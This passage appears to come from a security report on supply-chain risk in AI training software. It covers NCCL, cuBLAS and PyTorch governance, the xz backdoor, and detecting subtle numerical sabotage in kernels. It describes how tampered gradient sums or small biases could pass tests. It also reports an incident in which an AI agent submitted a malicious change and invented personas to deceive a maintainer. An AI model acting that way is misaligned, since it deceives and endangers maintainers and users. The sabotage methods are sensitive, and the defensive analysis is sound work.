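DeepSpeed is the best available evidence on what happens when a project leaves the company that ran it. Development has continued, with six releases in the first quarter of 2026, and the team holds monthly office hours for other developers. No single employer now seems to dominate the project. The Foundation owns the name and the repository, but the project could still lose its busiest engineer if Anyscale gave Tanaka a different job.

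Testing may be harder to sustain than coding. When Ruwase repaired failing tests in November 2026, two of the workflows that should have checked his change on GPUs were switched off. Another had a three-hour limit, but the test suite had taken nearly four hours on the machines he used, so he reported results from those machines instead. Microsoft could have had the same problem, but a project with no wealthy owner has to find someone to pay for GPUs and maintain its test servers. DeepSpeed's test servers have also had a security weakness.

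### Does company control make the code safer?

Only Google employees can merge changes to XLA, so Google knows who they are, has interviewed them and can dismiss them for misconduct. PyTorch's rules for new Build and CI maintainers don't mention identity. PyTorch would therefore be a more promising target than XLA for an outsider trying to earn merge rights through useful work.

Stolen GitHub accounts are also less useful for attacking XLA. A thief with an outside contributor's account can only open pull requests, which anyone can do. Even a Google engineer's account would probably not be enough to merge a change, because merges go through the company's internal system. The exception would be an administrator's account with permission to write directly to the public repository, which would bypass Google's internal controls.

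Google's internal tests, like Meta's tests of PyTorch, catch many honest mistakes but not all of them. In 2025, a fault in XLA degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude. Tests are even weaker against sabotage, because an attacker who can read them can write a change that passes. If the tests are secret, an outside attacker has to guess what they check, but an employee can still read them.

Large companies also pay security staff who can respond to a flaw at short notice, but this helps outsiders only if they can reach those staff. In August 2024, Ecosyste.ms recorded no security policy in Triton's repository. A researcher would normally look there for instructions on reporting a flaw privately. OpenAI's security team may well have handled such reports anyway, but a project with a wealthy sponsor can still lack basic preparations.

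The main drawback of company control is that outsiders see little of the review. A change that Google's engineers write for XLA appears on GitHub after their colleagues have approved it. Anyone can read the code, but only people inside Google can see the objections and the reasons for overruling them. Few outsiders will closely study a finished change that they have no say over. Megatron-LM was even more closed until December 2025. Nvidia's move to GitHub should bring more scrutiny, but Nvidia will also run more of its tests where strangers can submit code, which creates a risk.

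With so little outside review, a dishonest employee is more dangerous. XLA requires a review for every change, including those by project members, so an employee acting alone would still have to deceive a colleague. But the two may share a manager and a deadline, and the reviewer has reason to trust someone who passed the same checks. An intruder in the company's internal review system, or a government that could give the company secret orders, could bypass all its reviewers at once. DeepSpeed's reviewers work for several companies, so an attacker would have to get past people who don't share an employer. However, there are so few of them that a malicious change might get through if one tired reviewer missed it.

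Company control probably protects users better against an outsider who tries to become a maintainer, but worse against an attack from within the company. Far more people could attempt the first kind of attack, which favours company control, but only for users who are willing to trust the company. Some of the largest users are competitors of these companies. Anthropic, for example, relies on projects led by engineers at Meta, Google and OpenAI.

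Each of these companies trains its own models with the project it leads, so deliberately sabotaging it would be reckless. Neglect would harm the company much less. Without breaking a promise to anyone, Google could assign fewer reviewers to the parts of XLA that only other companies use, or OpenAI could limit Triton to the chips OpenAI buys. Meta already has the people and tests to keep its own version of Triton running if OpenAI did that. A developer that has only installed the public package would have to learn how to build and test a compiler while its training runs were on hold.

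## Nvidia's libraries: CUDA, cuDNN and NCCL

Google and OpenAI decide what goes into XLA and Triton, but anyone can read the source code. Nvidia publishes the source code for only some of the software that its GPUs need. Outsiders can read the code for NCCL, the library that carries gradients between GPUs, but not for cuBLAS, which does much of the arithmetic. A developer that trains on Nvidia's chips has to trust the closed parts or test them without seeing the code.

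### Which parts are open

Nvidia lists NCCL, CUTLASS and the Linux kernel modules of its driver among its open-source projects. Several other components are partly open:

| Component | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL | The whole library | – |
| CUTLASS | C++ templates for matrix kernels | The compiler for its Python version, CuTeDSL, as released in 2025 |
| cuDNN | The front end that programs call | Most of the kernels |
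| cuBLAS | – | The library |
| CUDA toolkit | CUDA Tile IR and some C++ building blocks | Most of the compiler, the assembler and the runtime library |
| Driver | The modules that load into the Linux kernel | The library that programs call, and the GPU's firmware |

Nvidia put CUDA Tile IR on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence in December 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *NVIDIA open-sources CUDA Tile IR on GitHub*). Tile IR is an intermediate representation, a format one compiler stage uses to pass a program to the next. Other companies can now write tools that produce this format, but Nvidia's closed assembler still turns the result into machine instructions.

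Nearly every kernel for an Nvidia GPU, including NCCL's, goes through that assembler, whether it was written in CUDA C++ or Triton. A developer that reads NCCL's source and compiles it in-house therefore still trusts closed software, which could add a backdoor as the compiler in *ImpNet* did.

Nvidia's driver is only partly open source. Nvidia published the source code of the kernel modules in 2022, and its Blackwell GPUs work only with these open modules. But firmware running on a control processor inside the GPU does much of the work, and Nvidia ships this firmware as a signed binary file.

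An assessor of a closed component can record its version, compare the file with Nvidia's official copy and test what it computes, but can't see who wrote or approved a change. Disassembling the file would recover the machine instructions, but the CUDA licence has long forbidden reverse engineering, and a library like cuBLAS contains far more kernels than anyone could check this way. A regulator or a very large customer could ask Nvidia to share the source code in confidence.

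### All-reduce with four GPUs

In data-parallel training, all-reduce adds up the gradients from all the copies of the model and gives every copy the totals. According to Nvidia (2026), NCCL runs each operation as a single kernel that handles both the communication and the arithmetic.

Suppose GPUs A, B, C and D each hold a gradient of four numbers. They form a ring in which A sends to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. In step 1, A sends its first number, B its second, C its third and D its fourth. Each GPU adds the number it receives to its own number in the same position. In steps 2 and 3, each GPU passes on the sum it has just computed.

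| | GPU A | GPU B | GPU C | GPU D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 5, 3 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 4 |
| After step 1 | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 3, 1, 5, 3 | 4, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 4, 4 |
| After step 2 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 3, 1, 5, 11 | 7, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 6, 4, 4 |
| After step 3 | 1, 8, 7, 8 | 3, 1, 12, 11 | 7, 4, 2, 12 | 8, 6, 4, 4 |
| After step 6 | 8, 8, 12, 12 | 8, 8, 12, 12 | 8, 8, 12, 12 | 8, 8, 12, 12 |

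In the first position, A sends its 1 to B, which adds 2 to make 3. C adds 4 to make 7, and D adds 1 to make 8, the total for all four GPUs. After these three steps, each GPU has one finished total. Steps 4 to 6 only copy these totals around the ring, overwriting the partial sums. Dividing by four gives the average gradient: 2, 2, 3, 3.

Each GPU has sent six numbers to average a gradient of four numbers. With *n* GPUs, each one sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the gradient, which stays below twice even with thousands of GPUs. But the number of steps grows with *n*, so a ring is slow for small messages. NCCL can use a tree for those instead, as *The Landscape of GPU-Centric Communication* (2024) describes.

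Suppose that B makes a mistake in step 1 and computes 1 + 2 = 4. C then gets 8 instead of 7, and D gets 9. All four GPUs end up with 9 as the first total and make the same wrong update to the model. Comparing their copies of the model would not reveal the mistake, because the copies match. A mistake in the copying phase is easier to catch. If A received the correct 8 and passed on a 9 in step 5, B and C would have a different total from A and D. Sabotage through NCCL would therefore be harder to detect if it altered the additions rather than the copying.

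Runs that divide the weights among GPUs stop after the first three steps. Each GPU updates its own share of the weights and sends the result to the others, so a wrong total still reaches every copy.

### How changes to NCCL reach a training run

Nvidia used to pay little attention to outside contributions. In spring 2024, NCCL's *Pull requests* page still listed changes proposed the previous December, including one on performance with large numbers of machines. Nvidia added a guide for contributors in NCCL 2.29.2 and switched to the Apache 2.0 licence in 2.29.7.

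The release notes suggest that outsiders have had more success since then. The notes for 2.29.7 cite no pull requests, those for 2.30.3 cite four, and Nvidia's *NCCL Release 2.31.2*, out by August 2026, cites 17. One of the 17 came from the team behind Amazon's network hardware. Some of the others may come from Nvidia's own engineers, so 17 is an upper limit on outside contributions. The same release has a settings field that other companies can define themselves, which Nvidia added to make custom forks easier to integrate.

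Nvidia still decides which changes to NCCL to accept. It publishes what its *NCCL* page calls the "official and tested builds" and signs the Linux packages with its own keys. Anyone can compile and package NCCL themselves, and *NCCL Release 2.30.7* added a way to build a Python wheel from the source.

Signing keys only help while Nvidia keeps them safe. In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and stole source code, employees' passwords and two expired certificates for signing Windows software. Criminals then used the certificates to sign malware. Nvidia began replacing the keys for its Linux packages that April. The release notes give only a general security reason, so the link to the breach is a guess.

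Most PyTorch users never choose a version of NCCL, because PyTorch's standard Linux wheels require specific versions of Nvidia's Python packages. The libraries in those packages load into the training process along with PyTorch. Some builds have NCCL compiled into PyTorch itself, so updating the machine's separate copy has no effect. Google Cloud also publishes NCCL builds for its own network, with a hash for each file. One machine may hold several copies from different publishers, so an assessor should check which version the running process loaded.

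This also determines how quickly a fix arrives. A developer that builds its own software can take a fix from GitHub the same day, while one that uses the standard wheels usually waits for PyTorch to adopt the new version. Programs that call NCCL from inside their own GPU kernels may also need recompiling. Driver updates are the most disruptive because the operator has to stop every job on the machine.

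### Faults and security flaws

NCCL's release notes list three recent faults that could corrupt data even without an attack. Version 2.28.7 fixed one that affected small messages and grouped operations. Version 2.30.3 fixed one that occurred when data started at an awkward position in memory, and 2.31.2 fixed one that occurred when several buffers shared one block of memory. All three involved symmetric memory, a fairly new feature that gives every GPU in a group a matching buffer.

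Nvidia lists these faults among ordinary bug fixes, so an assessor who reads only security bulletins could miss them. Yet silently corrupted gradients may matter more to a training run than many flaws with a security rating. Nvidia doesn't say in the notes how often the faults occurred or whether they damaged anyone's model.

Crashes are less worrying because somebody notices them. In *Collective operations timeout on dual spark during distributed training*, a user of two small Nvidia machines describes a run that completed 1,155,873 collective operations before one machine crashed inside NCCL. The other machine timed out 61 seconds later. The user blamed corrupted memory and named the NCCL function where the crash happened. That function's source is public, so other people can check the diagnosis.

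Nvidia reports security flaws in bulletins that list the affected versions and rate the severity from 0 to 10. Two of the most serious in 2024 and 2025, both rated 9.0, were in its Container Toolkit, which gives programs in containers access to the GPU (CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266). The security company Wiz found both, and showed that an attacker could use the second to take over the host machine with a three-line file of build instructions. The risk is serious for a cloud company whose customers share machines, but smaller for a developer that runs only its own containers.

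CVE-2024-0126, a driver flaw from October 2024 with a severity score of 8.2 out of 10, let an attacker who already had some privileges gain more. In February 2025, Palo Alto Networks reported nine flaws in two Nvidia tools for examining compiled CUDA code. Nvidia rated them low severity, but an auditor might well use these tools to open a suspicious file.

### Replacing Nvidia's software

Developers can replace some of Nvidia's software and keep its chips, or switch to other chips and leave all of it behind. Nearly all of these routes make the developer dependent on another company:

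| Route | Nvidia software that remains | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's NCCLX | Part of NCCL, cuBLAS, cuDNN, the compiler and the driver | Meta |
| AMD's GPUs with RCCL | None | AMD |
| Meta's MTIA 300 chip | None | None for Meta, which designs the chip and the library |
| Google's TPUs | None | Google |
| Amazon's Trainium | None | Amazon, and Google for XLA |

NCCLX is the version of NCCL that Meta built for Llama 4. It sends each request either to the ordinary NCCL code or to CTran, Meta's own software for moving data (Si, Balaji and colleagues, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, 2025). NCCL copied data into an intermediate buffer before sending it, which used some of the GPU's computing power. CTran sends the data straight from where PyTorch stored it and uses the CPU to manage the transfer.

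With NCCLX, each training step of Llama 4 took up to 12% less time than with NCCL, and a run on 96,000 GPUs started up to 11 times faster. NCCLX also handles hardware failures better. Groups of about 4,000 GPUs each train a full copy of the model, and the groups average their gradients at the end of every step using a ring like the one above. If a machine fails, its group drops out and the others continue.

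Meta still needed Nvidia's help with the GPU driver, which has to register a block of GPU memory before the network can read it. Registration sometimes took 100 milliseconds instead of a few. Meta traced the delays to processes waiting for one another inside the driver, and Si and colleagues say they were working with Nvidia on a fix. If Meta couldn't simply fix the driver itself, smaller developers probably can't either.

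The paper has 38 authors, which gives some idea of how many people the work took. Other developers can use NCCLX without hiring such a team because Meta released it along with torchcomms, but they would then depend on Meta as well as Nvidia. PyTorch's *torchcomms* describes the software as an experimental way for PyTorch to call communication libraries. In *PyTorch distributed is changing and TorchComms is why*, Maitra (2026) wrote that most PyTorch users were still using the older interface, c10d.

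Switching libraries can be technically simple. *HOCCL* (2026) presents a research extension of NCCL whose core is a little over 3,000 lines of C++. Users select it by changing one environment variable. The drawback is that anyone who can install a library and set a variable on the training machines can change which code handles the gradients.

Replacing cuBLAS is harder because, as Si and colleagues note, developers' own kernels are often slower. In Nvidia's Llama-3 405B measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time, so a replacement that took 10% longer would lengthen the whole run by about 7%. On a large cluster, the extra time would cost a lot of money, and the only benefit would be code that people can read.

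Moving to AMD's chips removes Nvidia altogether. It also gives assessors more to inspect, because AMD publishes the source of most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, though not the GPU's firmware. But AMD developed its RCCL library from NCCL and follows NCCL's version numbers, so an assessor should check whether a fault in NCCL also exists in RCCL. AMD's *RCCL Documentation* lists AMD's own compiler and runtime as requirements. Meta (2026) released an enhanced version, RCCLX, in February, but had moved only some of CTran's features to AMD's chips by then.

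Meta has also built a chip, the MTIA 300, with its own communication library. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) reports that dedicated hardware on the chip exchanges and adds up the numbers, so communication slows the main computation by less than 0.5%. PyTorch programs can use the library through c10d or torchcomms. But Meta designed the chip mainly to train models that rank and recommend content, so it is not evidence that Meta could train its largest language models without Nvidia. A company that builds its own library also has to keep people who understand it. The work took more than sixty authors, and nearly a quarter of them had left Meta by the time the paper appeared.

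Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium suit more developers, because customers can rent them. On TPUs, XLA plans the communication between chips and Google's closed libtpu library runs the program, so a developer swaps Nvidia's closed binaries for Google's. On Trainium, a developer depends on both Amazon's software and Google's XLA. A developer moving to either chip has to rewrite the kernels its engineers tuned for Nvidia's GPUs. A developer that uses several kinds of chip, as Anthropic may do, can move work if one supplier has a problem, but a flaw in any supplier's software could affect some of its training.

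### Does closed source keep attackers out?

Outsiders can't submit pull requests for cuBLAS, so they can't work towards merge rights the way they can in PyTorch. To change the library, an attacker would need a job at Nvidia, an employee's account or access to its build servers.

But this protection comes from Nvidia's control over who may change the code, and Nvidia could keep that control if it published the source. For example, it could put cuBLAS on GitHub and reject every contribution. Secrecy does make existing flaws harder to find, though Palo Alto Networks found nine in closed tools, and Lapsus$ stole source code that Nvidia's customers have never seen.

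NCCL is open source, but it changes so quickly that one careful reading soon goes out of date. Hu and colleagues based their detailed study on version 2.19.1. Nvidia added symmetric memory later, so the study could not have found any of the three corruption faults. Still, people outside Nvidia do find problems. The 2.31.2 release notes link the corruption fix to a public report on GitHub and nine other fixes to pull requests.

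The case against secrecy is strongest for attacks from inside Nvidia. If a dishonest employee altered a kernel in cuBLAS, only colleagues could notice the change in the source. Outsiders would have to detect it from the library's output, which is hard if the kernel gives wrong results only on rare inputs. A similar change in NCCL would at least be visible to Meta's engineers, who know the code well and have a strong reason to read it.

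Users would be safest from sabotage if Nvidia published the source and kept its strict control over changes. Nvidia has a commercial reason not to publish, since competitors could learn from kernels that took years to tune. It could instead let a few auditors read the source and rebuild the libraries to check that the files it ships match. The auditors would also need the assembler's source, because otherwise their check would rely on another closed program.

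## Could an attacker become a maintainer?

At least one attacker has become a maintainer. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan did useful work for xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Jia Tan became one of the project's two maintainers and then published a backdoor in it. xz is not training software, but training clusters also run on Linux, and an attacker could try the same approach on any project that accepts help from strangers.

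### How Jia Tan took over xz

Lasse Collin had maintained xz since 2009, unpaid and largely alone. On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent him a first patch, which added a settings file for text editors. Jia Tan then sent more patches, which look harmless even in hindsight, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 7 February 2022, Collin merged the first commit that listed Jia Tan's account as its author.

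That April, a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was slow to handle Jia Tan's work. In May a "Dennis Ens" joined in. Kumar wrote on 7 June that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied the next day that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens then suggested he hand over part of the project. On 29 June Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the email addresses used to pressure him never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data, so the attacker probably invented these people.

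By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan was merging changes directly. The Intercept (2024) reported that, as a co-maintainer, the account no longer needed anyone's approval. In January 2023 Collin built his last release before the attack, and Jia Tan built the next one in March. Two days later, Jia Tan changed the settings of a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source code so that its reports about xz went to Jia Tan. In January 2024 the project's website moved to a page Jia Tan controlled.

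Sources differ on some details of the handover. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates Jia Tan's first release to December 2022 and describes Jia Tan as the creator of the project's GitHub organisation. In Cox's timeline, Jia Tan joined the organisation in October 2022 as an ordinary member. This matters because an organisation's owner can remove the other maintainers.

In June 2023, someone using the name "Hans Jansen" contributed a small speed improvement, which Collin and Jia Tan merged. The backdoor later relied on it. Jansen may have been a genuine contributor, but in March 2024 someone using the same name urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the infected release.

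Jia Tan added the main part of the backdoor to the public repository on 23 February 2024, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated them was only in the release archive, the packaged source code from which Linux distributors build their own versions, so someone who read every line in the repository would have missed it. An extra file in the archive wasn't suspicious, because release archives normally contain some files that the repository lacks. Jia Tan evidently also held the project's signing key, as Anthony Liguori (2024) pointed out on a security mailing list, so a valid signature didn't show that a release was safe.

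The infected versions came out on 24 February and 9 March. They let the holder of a secret key run commands on the targeted systems through ssh, the usual program for logging in to a server remotely.

Cox reports in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed ssh on his Debian machine using an unusual amount of processor time to reject the login attempts that strangers constantly make on any server. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the infected library and 0.299 seconds without it. He traced the extra half-second to xz, warned Debian and other distributors on 28 March, and published his findings the next day. By then the infected release had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and no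 one is known to have used the backdoor.

The operation took almost two and a half years. Przymus and Durieux found that only eight of Jia Tan's commits were malicious, and that documentation and translations made up most of the account's contributions.

### Would the same plan work on a training framework?

The table applies the main stages of the attack to four training projects and to FlashAttention, an example of a small kernel library. The verdicts are inferences from each project's rules and known practices. "Unclear" means an assessor would have to ask the project.

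| Stage | PyTorch | JAX | Triton | DeepSpeed | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a reputation with small patches | Lets it pass | Lets it pass | Lets it pass | Lets it pass | Lets it pass |
| Pressing a maintainer to share rights | Slows it: several people usually decide | Probably stops it: Google controls merging | Slows it: the lead confirms core maintainers | Slows it slightly: few people, but at several companies | May let it pass: one research group decides |
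| Preparing the ground with a speed improvement | Slows it if the change is substantial: public discussion | Slows it: Google's engineers review it | Slows it: maintainers weigh speed against complexity | Unclear | Unclear |
| Merging without a colleague | Slows it: the bot requires an approval | Probably stops it: internal review | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Taking over releases | Slows it: the project's servers build them | Stops an outsider: Google controls the packages | Unclear | Unclear | May let it pass |
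| Staying unnoticed after release | Slows it: Meta runs the newest code | Slows it: Google trains its own models with JAX | Slows it: Meta tests for lost speed | Slows it less: some GPU tests were off in November 2026 | Unclear |

None of these projects would stop an attacker from building a reputation, because open-source maintainers want useful patches from strangers. The projects differ more in how they grant merge rights. Jia Tan had to persuade only one exhausted maintainer, while an attacker would have to persuade several people at PyTorch and might contribute to JAX for years without being able to merge anything.

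The verdicts for JAX are based on the assumption that JAX merges changes from Google's internal review system, as Orbax does. If so, Jia Tan's plan would fail because the volunteer would need to become a Google employee.

Under Triton's rules, core maintainers may reject a performance improvement if the gain doesn't justify the added complexity. Jansen's change to xz, which laid the groundwork for the backdoor, added an unusual mechanism for a small gain in speed. A Triton maintainer might have rejected a change like that without suspecting an attack.

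PyTorch's approval requirement guarantees that two accounts take part in a change, but not two people, since a dishonest maintainer could approve a patch from an account they secretly control. The project could reduce this risk by requiring two maintainers to approve changes from newcomers. Even an honest reviewer can miss things. In February 2024 Jia Tan disabled one of xz's security features with a tiny typo, and the commit lists Collin as the person who accepted it.

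FlashAttention is the closest match to xz, because a small group maintains code that much larger organisations use. A company that depends on such a library could pay for a reviewer. Collin, xz's maintainer, told his mailing list in May 2022 that his resources were too limited, nearly two years before the backdoor appeared.

### Applying PyTorch's admission rule to Jia Tan

PyTorch's Build and CI module, which handles releases, would be the natural target for someone copying the xz attack. Jia Tan would have met the module's minimum of six merged commits for maintainers by 14 June 2022, less than eight months after the first patch. Most of that time passed because Collin was slow.

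A higher minimum number of commits would have done little to stop Jia Tan. The account wrote more than 500 patches for various projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Counting commits shows that a candidate is willing to work, but an attacker can be willing too.

The vote is the main protection. Only current maintainers vote, so Kumar and Ens could not have taken part. Jia Tan would have needed support from three of the five maintainers and no objections. Any of the five could have asked for a video call or checked whether anybody had met the candidate. But the rule doesn't require either, and a maintainer who supports a candidate mainly because two colleagues already have adds little protection.

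The two-day wait is also short. Its stated purpose is to give most contributors a chance to see the proposal, but a maintainer who is away for a week could return to find a new maintainer they would have opposed.

The rule weakens when a module has fewer than three maintainers, because PyTorch then requires all of them to vote in favour instead of requiring three votes. A sole maintainer could therefore admit a newcomer, as happened at xz. Build and CI is still far from that point, but PyTorch could prevent this by requiring core maintainers to make up the missing votes.

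### Volunteering, being hired or stealing an account

An attacker who wants merge rights can earn them as a volunteer, get a job at the company that employs the maintainers, or steal a maintainer's account. Account theft is by far the most common of the three in the public record.

*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* looked for the way in that attackers used in 18 incidents:

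| How the attacker got in | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Deceiving a maintainer into revealing login details (phishing) | 5 |
| Unsafe settings on CI servers | 5 |
| Stolen or exposed access tokens | 2 to 5 |
| A maintainer or owner handing over control | 2 or 3 |
| Re-registering abandoned domains and usernames | 1 |

The ranges reflect three incidents whose cause is uncertain. Of the 18 incidents, xz is the only one in which the survey describes a volunteer earning a maintainer's trust. In the other confirmed handover, the attacker bought the project's domain name and GitHub organisation. The survey doesn't attribute any incident to an employee an attacker had placed in a company.

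These counts measure frequency better than danger. They can't include patient attackers who haven't yet struck or whom nobody has caught. The xz attacker nearly went uncaught, because Freund found the backdoor partly by luck. Dishonest employees may also be underrepresented, since the survey covers only open-source projects and a company that catches one has little reason to announce it.

Attacks through stolen accounts tend to be short. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) describes how North Korean hackers tricked the maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript library, in March 2026 and published infected versions that were gone within three hours. The first infected release of xz was public for more than a month. A developer that had waited a week before installing new versions would have avoided the axios attack but not the one on xz.

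Someone who stole a PyTorch maintainer's account could approve changes immediately, but the approvals would be public and the owner might notice them. The best defence is a login method that can't be phished, such as a passkey, which works only on the genuine site. One-time codes are not enough. They didn't protect one of the survey's phishing victims, who maintained several very popular JavaScript packages. Removing the rights of people who have stopped contributing would also leave fewer accounts to steal.

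Getting hired by Meta could be the shortest route to broad rights in PyTorch. If the old rule that lets the "metamates" group approve changes still applies, a new employee who joined that group could gain that power without votes from any module's maintainers. But the attacker would have to pass interviews under an identity that Meta could check, and could face prosecution. These risks would probably deter most criminals more than they would deter a government, which could recruit someone who already works there.

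An assessor with limited time should therefore check how maintainers log in before checking whether an attacker could become a maintainer, as Jia Tan did. Both checks are urgent for a library with only one or two maintainers.

### AI-written contributions and invented people

Jia Tan took advantage of an overworked maintainer and earned credit through routine contributions. Both tactics have become easier since 2024 because AI tools can write a plausible pull request in seconds. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) says that contributions have become easier to create but not easier to review.

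Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 across 76 projects, and maintainers had merged 11 of them. There were at most five a month until the summer of 2025, but 342 in May 2026. A quarter of the 1,786 were in Hugging Face's transformers library, which many PyTorch users rely on, and vLLM was affected too. The true numbers are higher, because the search found only projects that use words like "slop" in titles or labels.

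Hardly any of this looks like an attack. Maintainers raised the possibility of malicious code in just three cases. But it wastes their time and tries their patience. They gave no reason for closing or marking 439 of the pull requests, and Raskin and colleagues suspect that some were simply too tired to explain. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main concern in a Linux Foundation survey. CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes how Kyverno, a project for managing cloud software, received 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. One maintainer called the number alone "discouraging enough". Tired and discouraged maintainers are more likely to welcome a polite volunteer who offers to take over some of the work.

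AI also makes it easy to look like that volunteer. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), a maintainer, complains that someone can easily have an AI model pick projects, find faults and propose fixes without using or caring about the projects. His examples are job-seekers, but an attacker needs the same kind of contribution history. Jia Tan built much of that history from translations and corrections to documentation, apparently with automatic tools. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting such changes to the tool instead of the person, so that they don't add to anyone's reputation.

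In July 2026 an AI agent invented people to pressure a maintainer, much as Jia Tan's supporters had done. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could solve a hacking exercise. The models had internet access, and their developers' misuse filters were turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created false identities to argue for it. According to SC Media, a bystander warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, and the agent used another false account to discredit the bystander. The maintainer refused the change. AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor forbidden it to, and the test conditions were unusual. Still, the agent ran its campaign within about three days, whereas Kumar and Ens had needed more than two months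 to succeed.

Projects have mostly responded by restricting what strangers can send. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that this deals with the volume of contributions but not with trust, since Jia Tan published the backdoor from an account that was already trusted. Since June 2026, GitHub has let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Chiang reports that in October GitHub added automatic exemptions for accounts that are old enough or have had enough changes merged, and Jia Tan would eventually have qualified on either ground.

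curl, a tool for transferring data, avoids the flood of bad pull requests by making everyone pass about 200 automatic checks before a person looks at the change. PyTorch would find this harder to copy, because someone has to approve a newcomer's pull request before it can use the project's own test machines.

By 20 November 2026, one website that tracks open-source projects' rules on AI listed 221 projects, of which 24 banned AI-generated contributions and most of the others accepted them with conditions. JAX bars AI agents from submitting changes on their own. LLVM, on which Triton depends, requires contributors to label substantial AI-generated content. None of these rules establishes who a contributor is. Labels help reviewers when contributors are honest, but in Raskin and colleagues' study, contributors disclosed the use of AI at the outset in only 14% of pull requests.

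PyTorch doesn't accept AI-written code into its main repository unless a person has reviewed it. But in May 2026 it announced plans for RADAR, a system already in use inside Meta that would rate the risk of each change and automatically approve the safest ones. It would do this only for maintainers who already have approval rights over the files being changed. This would free reviewers for harder work and wouldn't directly help an outsider. But some maintainers' changes would no longer need a second person's approval, so an attacker could do more with a stolen account, or with maintainer status earned through two years of patient work. PyTorch could limit the danger by excluding new maintainers at first, and by never letting RADAR approve changes to the release machinery or to merge_rules.

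## Reviewing numerical and GPU code for sabotage

Attackers have to get a harmful change past whoever reviews it, unless they have permission to skip review. In most software, a wrong result can alert the reviewer. A training run does arithmetic on billions of numbers, and rounding makes nearly all of the results slightly wrong, so the reviewer has to judge whether an error is larger than rounding should produce.

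### Why correct kernels disagree

bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, keeps only two or three significant digits. In this format 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. A fast kernel splits a sum among thousands of threads and adds the numbers in a different order from a simple kernel, so two correct kernels often give slightly different results.

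Developers therefore compare a new kernel's output with that of a trusted reference, usually PyTorch's own slower version, and accept small differences. The usual rule accepts an output *o* if

|*o* − *r*| ≤ atol + rtol × |*r*|

where *r* is the reference's output, rtol is the relative tolerance, and atol is an absolute tolerance that matters for values near zero. In the PyTorch Foundation's documentation, the default rtol for bfloat16 is 0.016, so a result can be 1.6% off and still pass. drisspg (2025) explains that these tolerances exist to allow for rounding error, but the rule accepts any other error of the same size too.

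Many projects are more lenient. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers had loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. One vLLM test had used 0.5 for both the absolute and relative tolerances, and missed a fault that corrupted the output.

This has an innocent explanation. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of Shi's correct runs of kernels from Liger-Kernel, a library for training language models. In one case the kernel was almost exactly right and the PyTorch reference was 24% off. Reviewers who often see false alarms like these have little reason to suspect a pull request that relaxes a tolerance.

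Fast kernels are also long. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) checked a simple attention kernel that takes 477 lines in PTX, Nvidia's lowest-level documented language. A fast kernel for the same calculation takes 2,048 lines. Few people can judge such code, and most parts of PyTorch have only a handful of active maintainers.

### A bias that the default test accepts

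Suppose somebody changes a bfloat16 kernel so that every result is 0.05% too large. Rounding a number once in bfloat16 changes it by up to 0.4%, so a standard deviation of 0.2% is realistic for ordinary rounding error. The 1.6% tolerance is eight times that, so the kernel passes practically every time with or without the bias.

Averaging the signed errors reveals the change, because random errors mostly cancel out and a bias doesn't. The standard error of an average over 400 values is

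0.2% ÷ √400 = 0.01%

A bias of 0.05% is five times the standard error, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tests. The test takes very little compute, since one kernel can produce millions of values. The reference must be more precise than bfloat16, or its own errors could hide the bias. The inputs must also vary, because identical inputs repeat the same rounding error.

A uniform bias this small would probably do little harm. Making every gradient 0.05% larger has at most the effect of making the optimizer's steps 0.05% larger. An attacker would more likely want a change that acts only on certain inputs, and averaging is much worse at finding those. If a kernel is 1% off for one value in 10,000, the average moves by only 0.0001%, and reaching five standard errors takes 100 million values, which is still feasible. But if the attacker chooses a trigger that never appears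 in random test data, testing more values won't help.

Some honest mistakes are just as well hidden. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes a kernel in the FlagGems library that should subtract a small constant, ε, to recover a variance, but adds it instead. This makes the variance too large by 2ε. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the error is 0.002%, far below any bfloat16 tolerance. But when the variance is as small as ε, the result is three times the true value.

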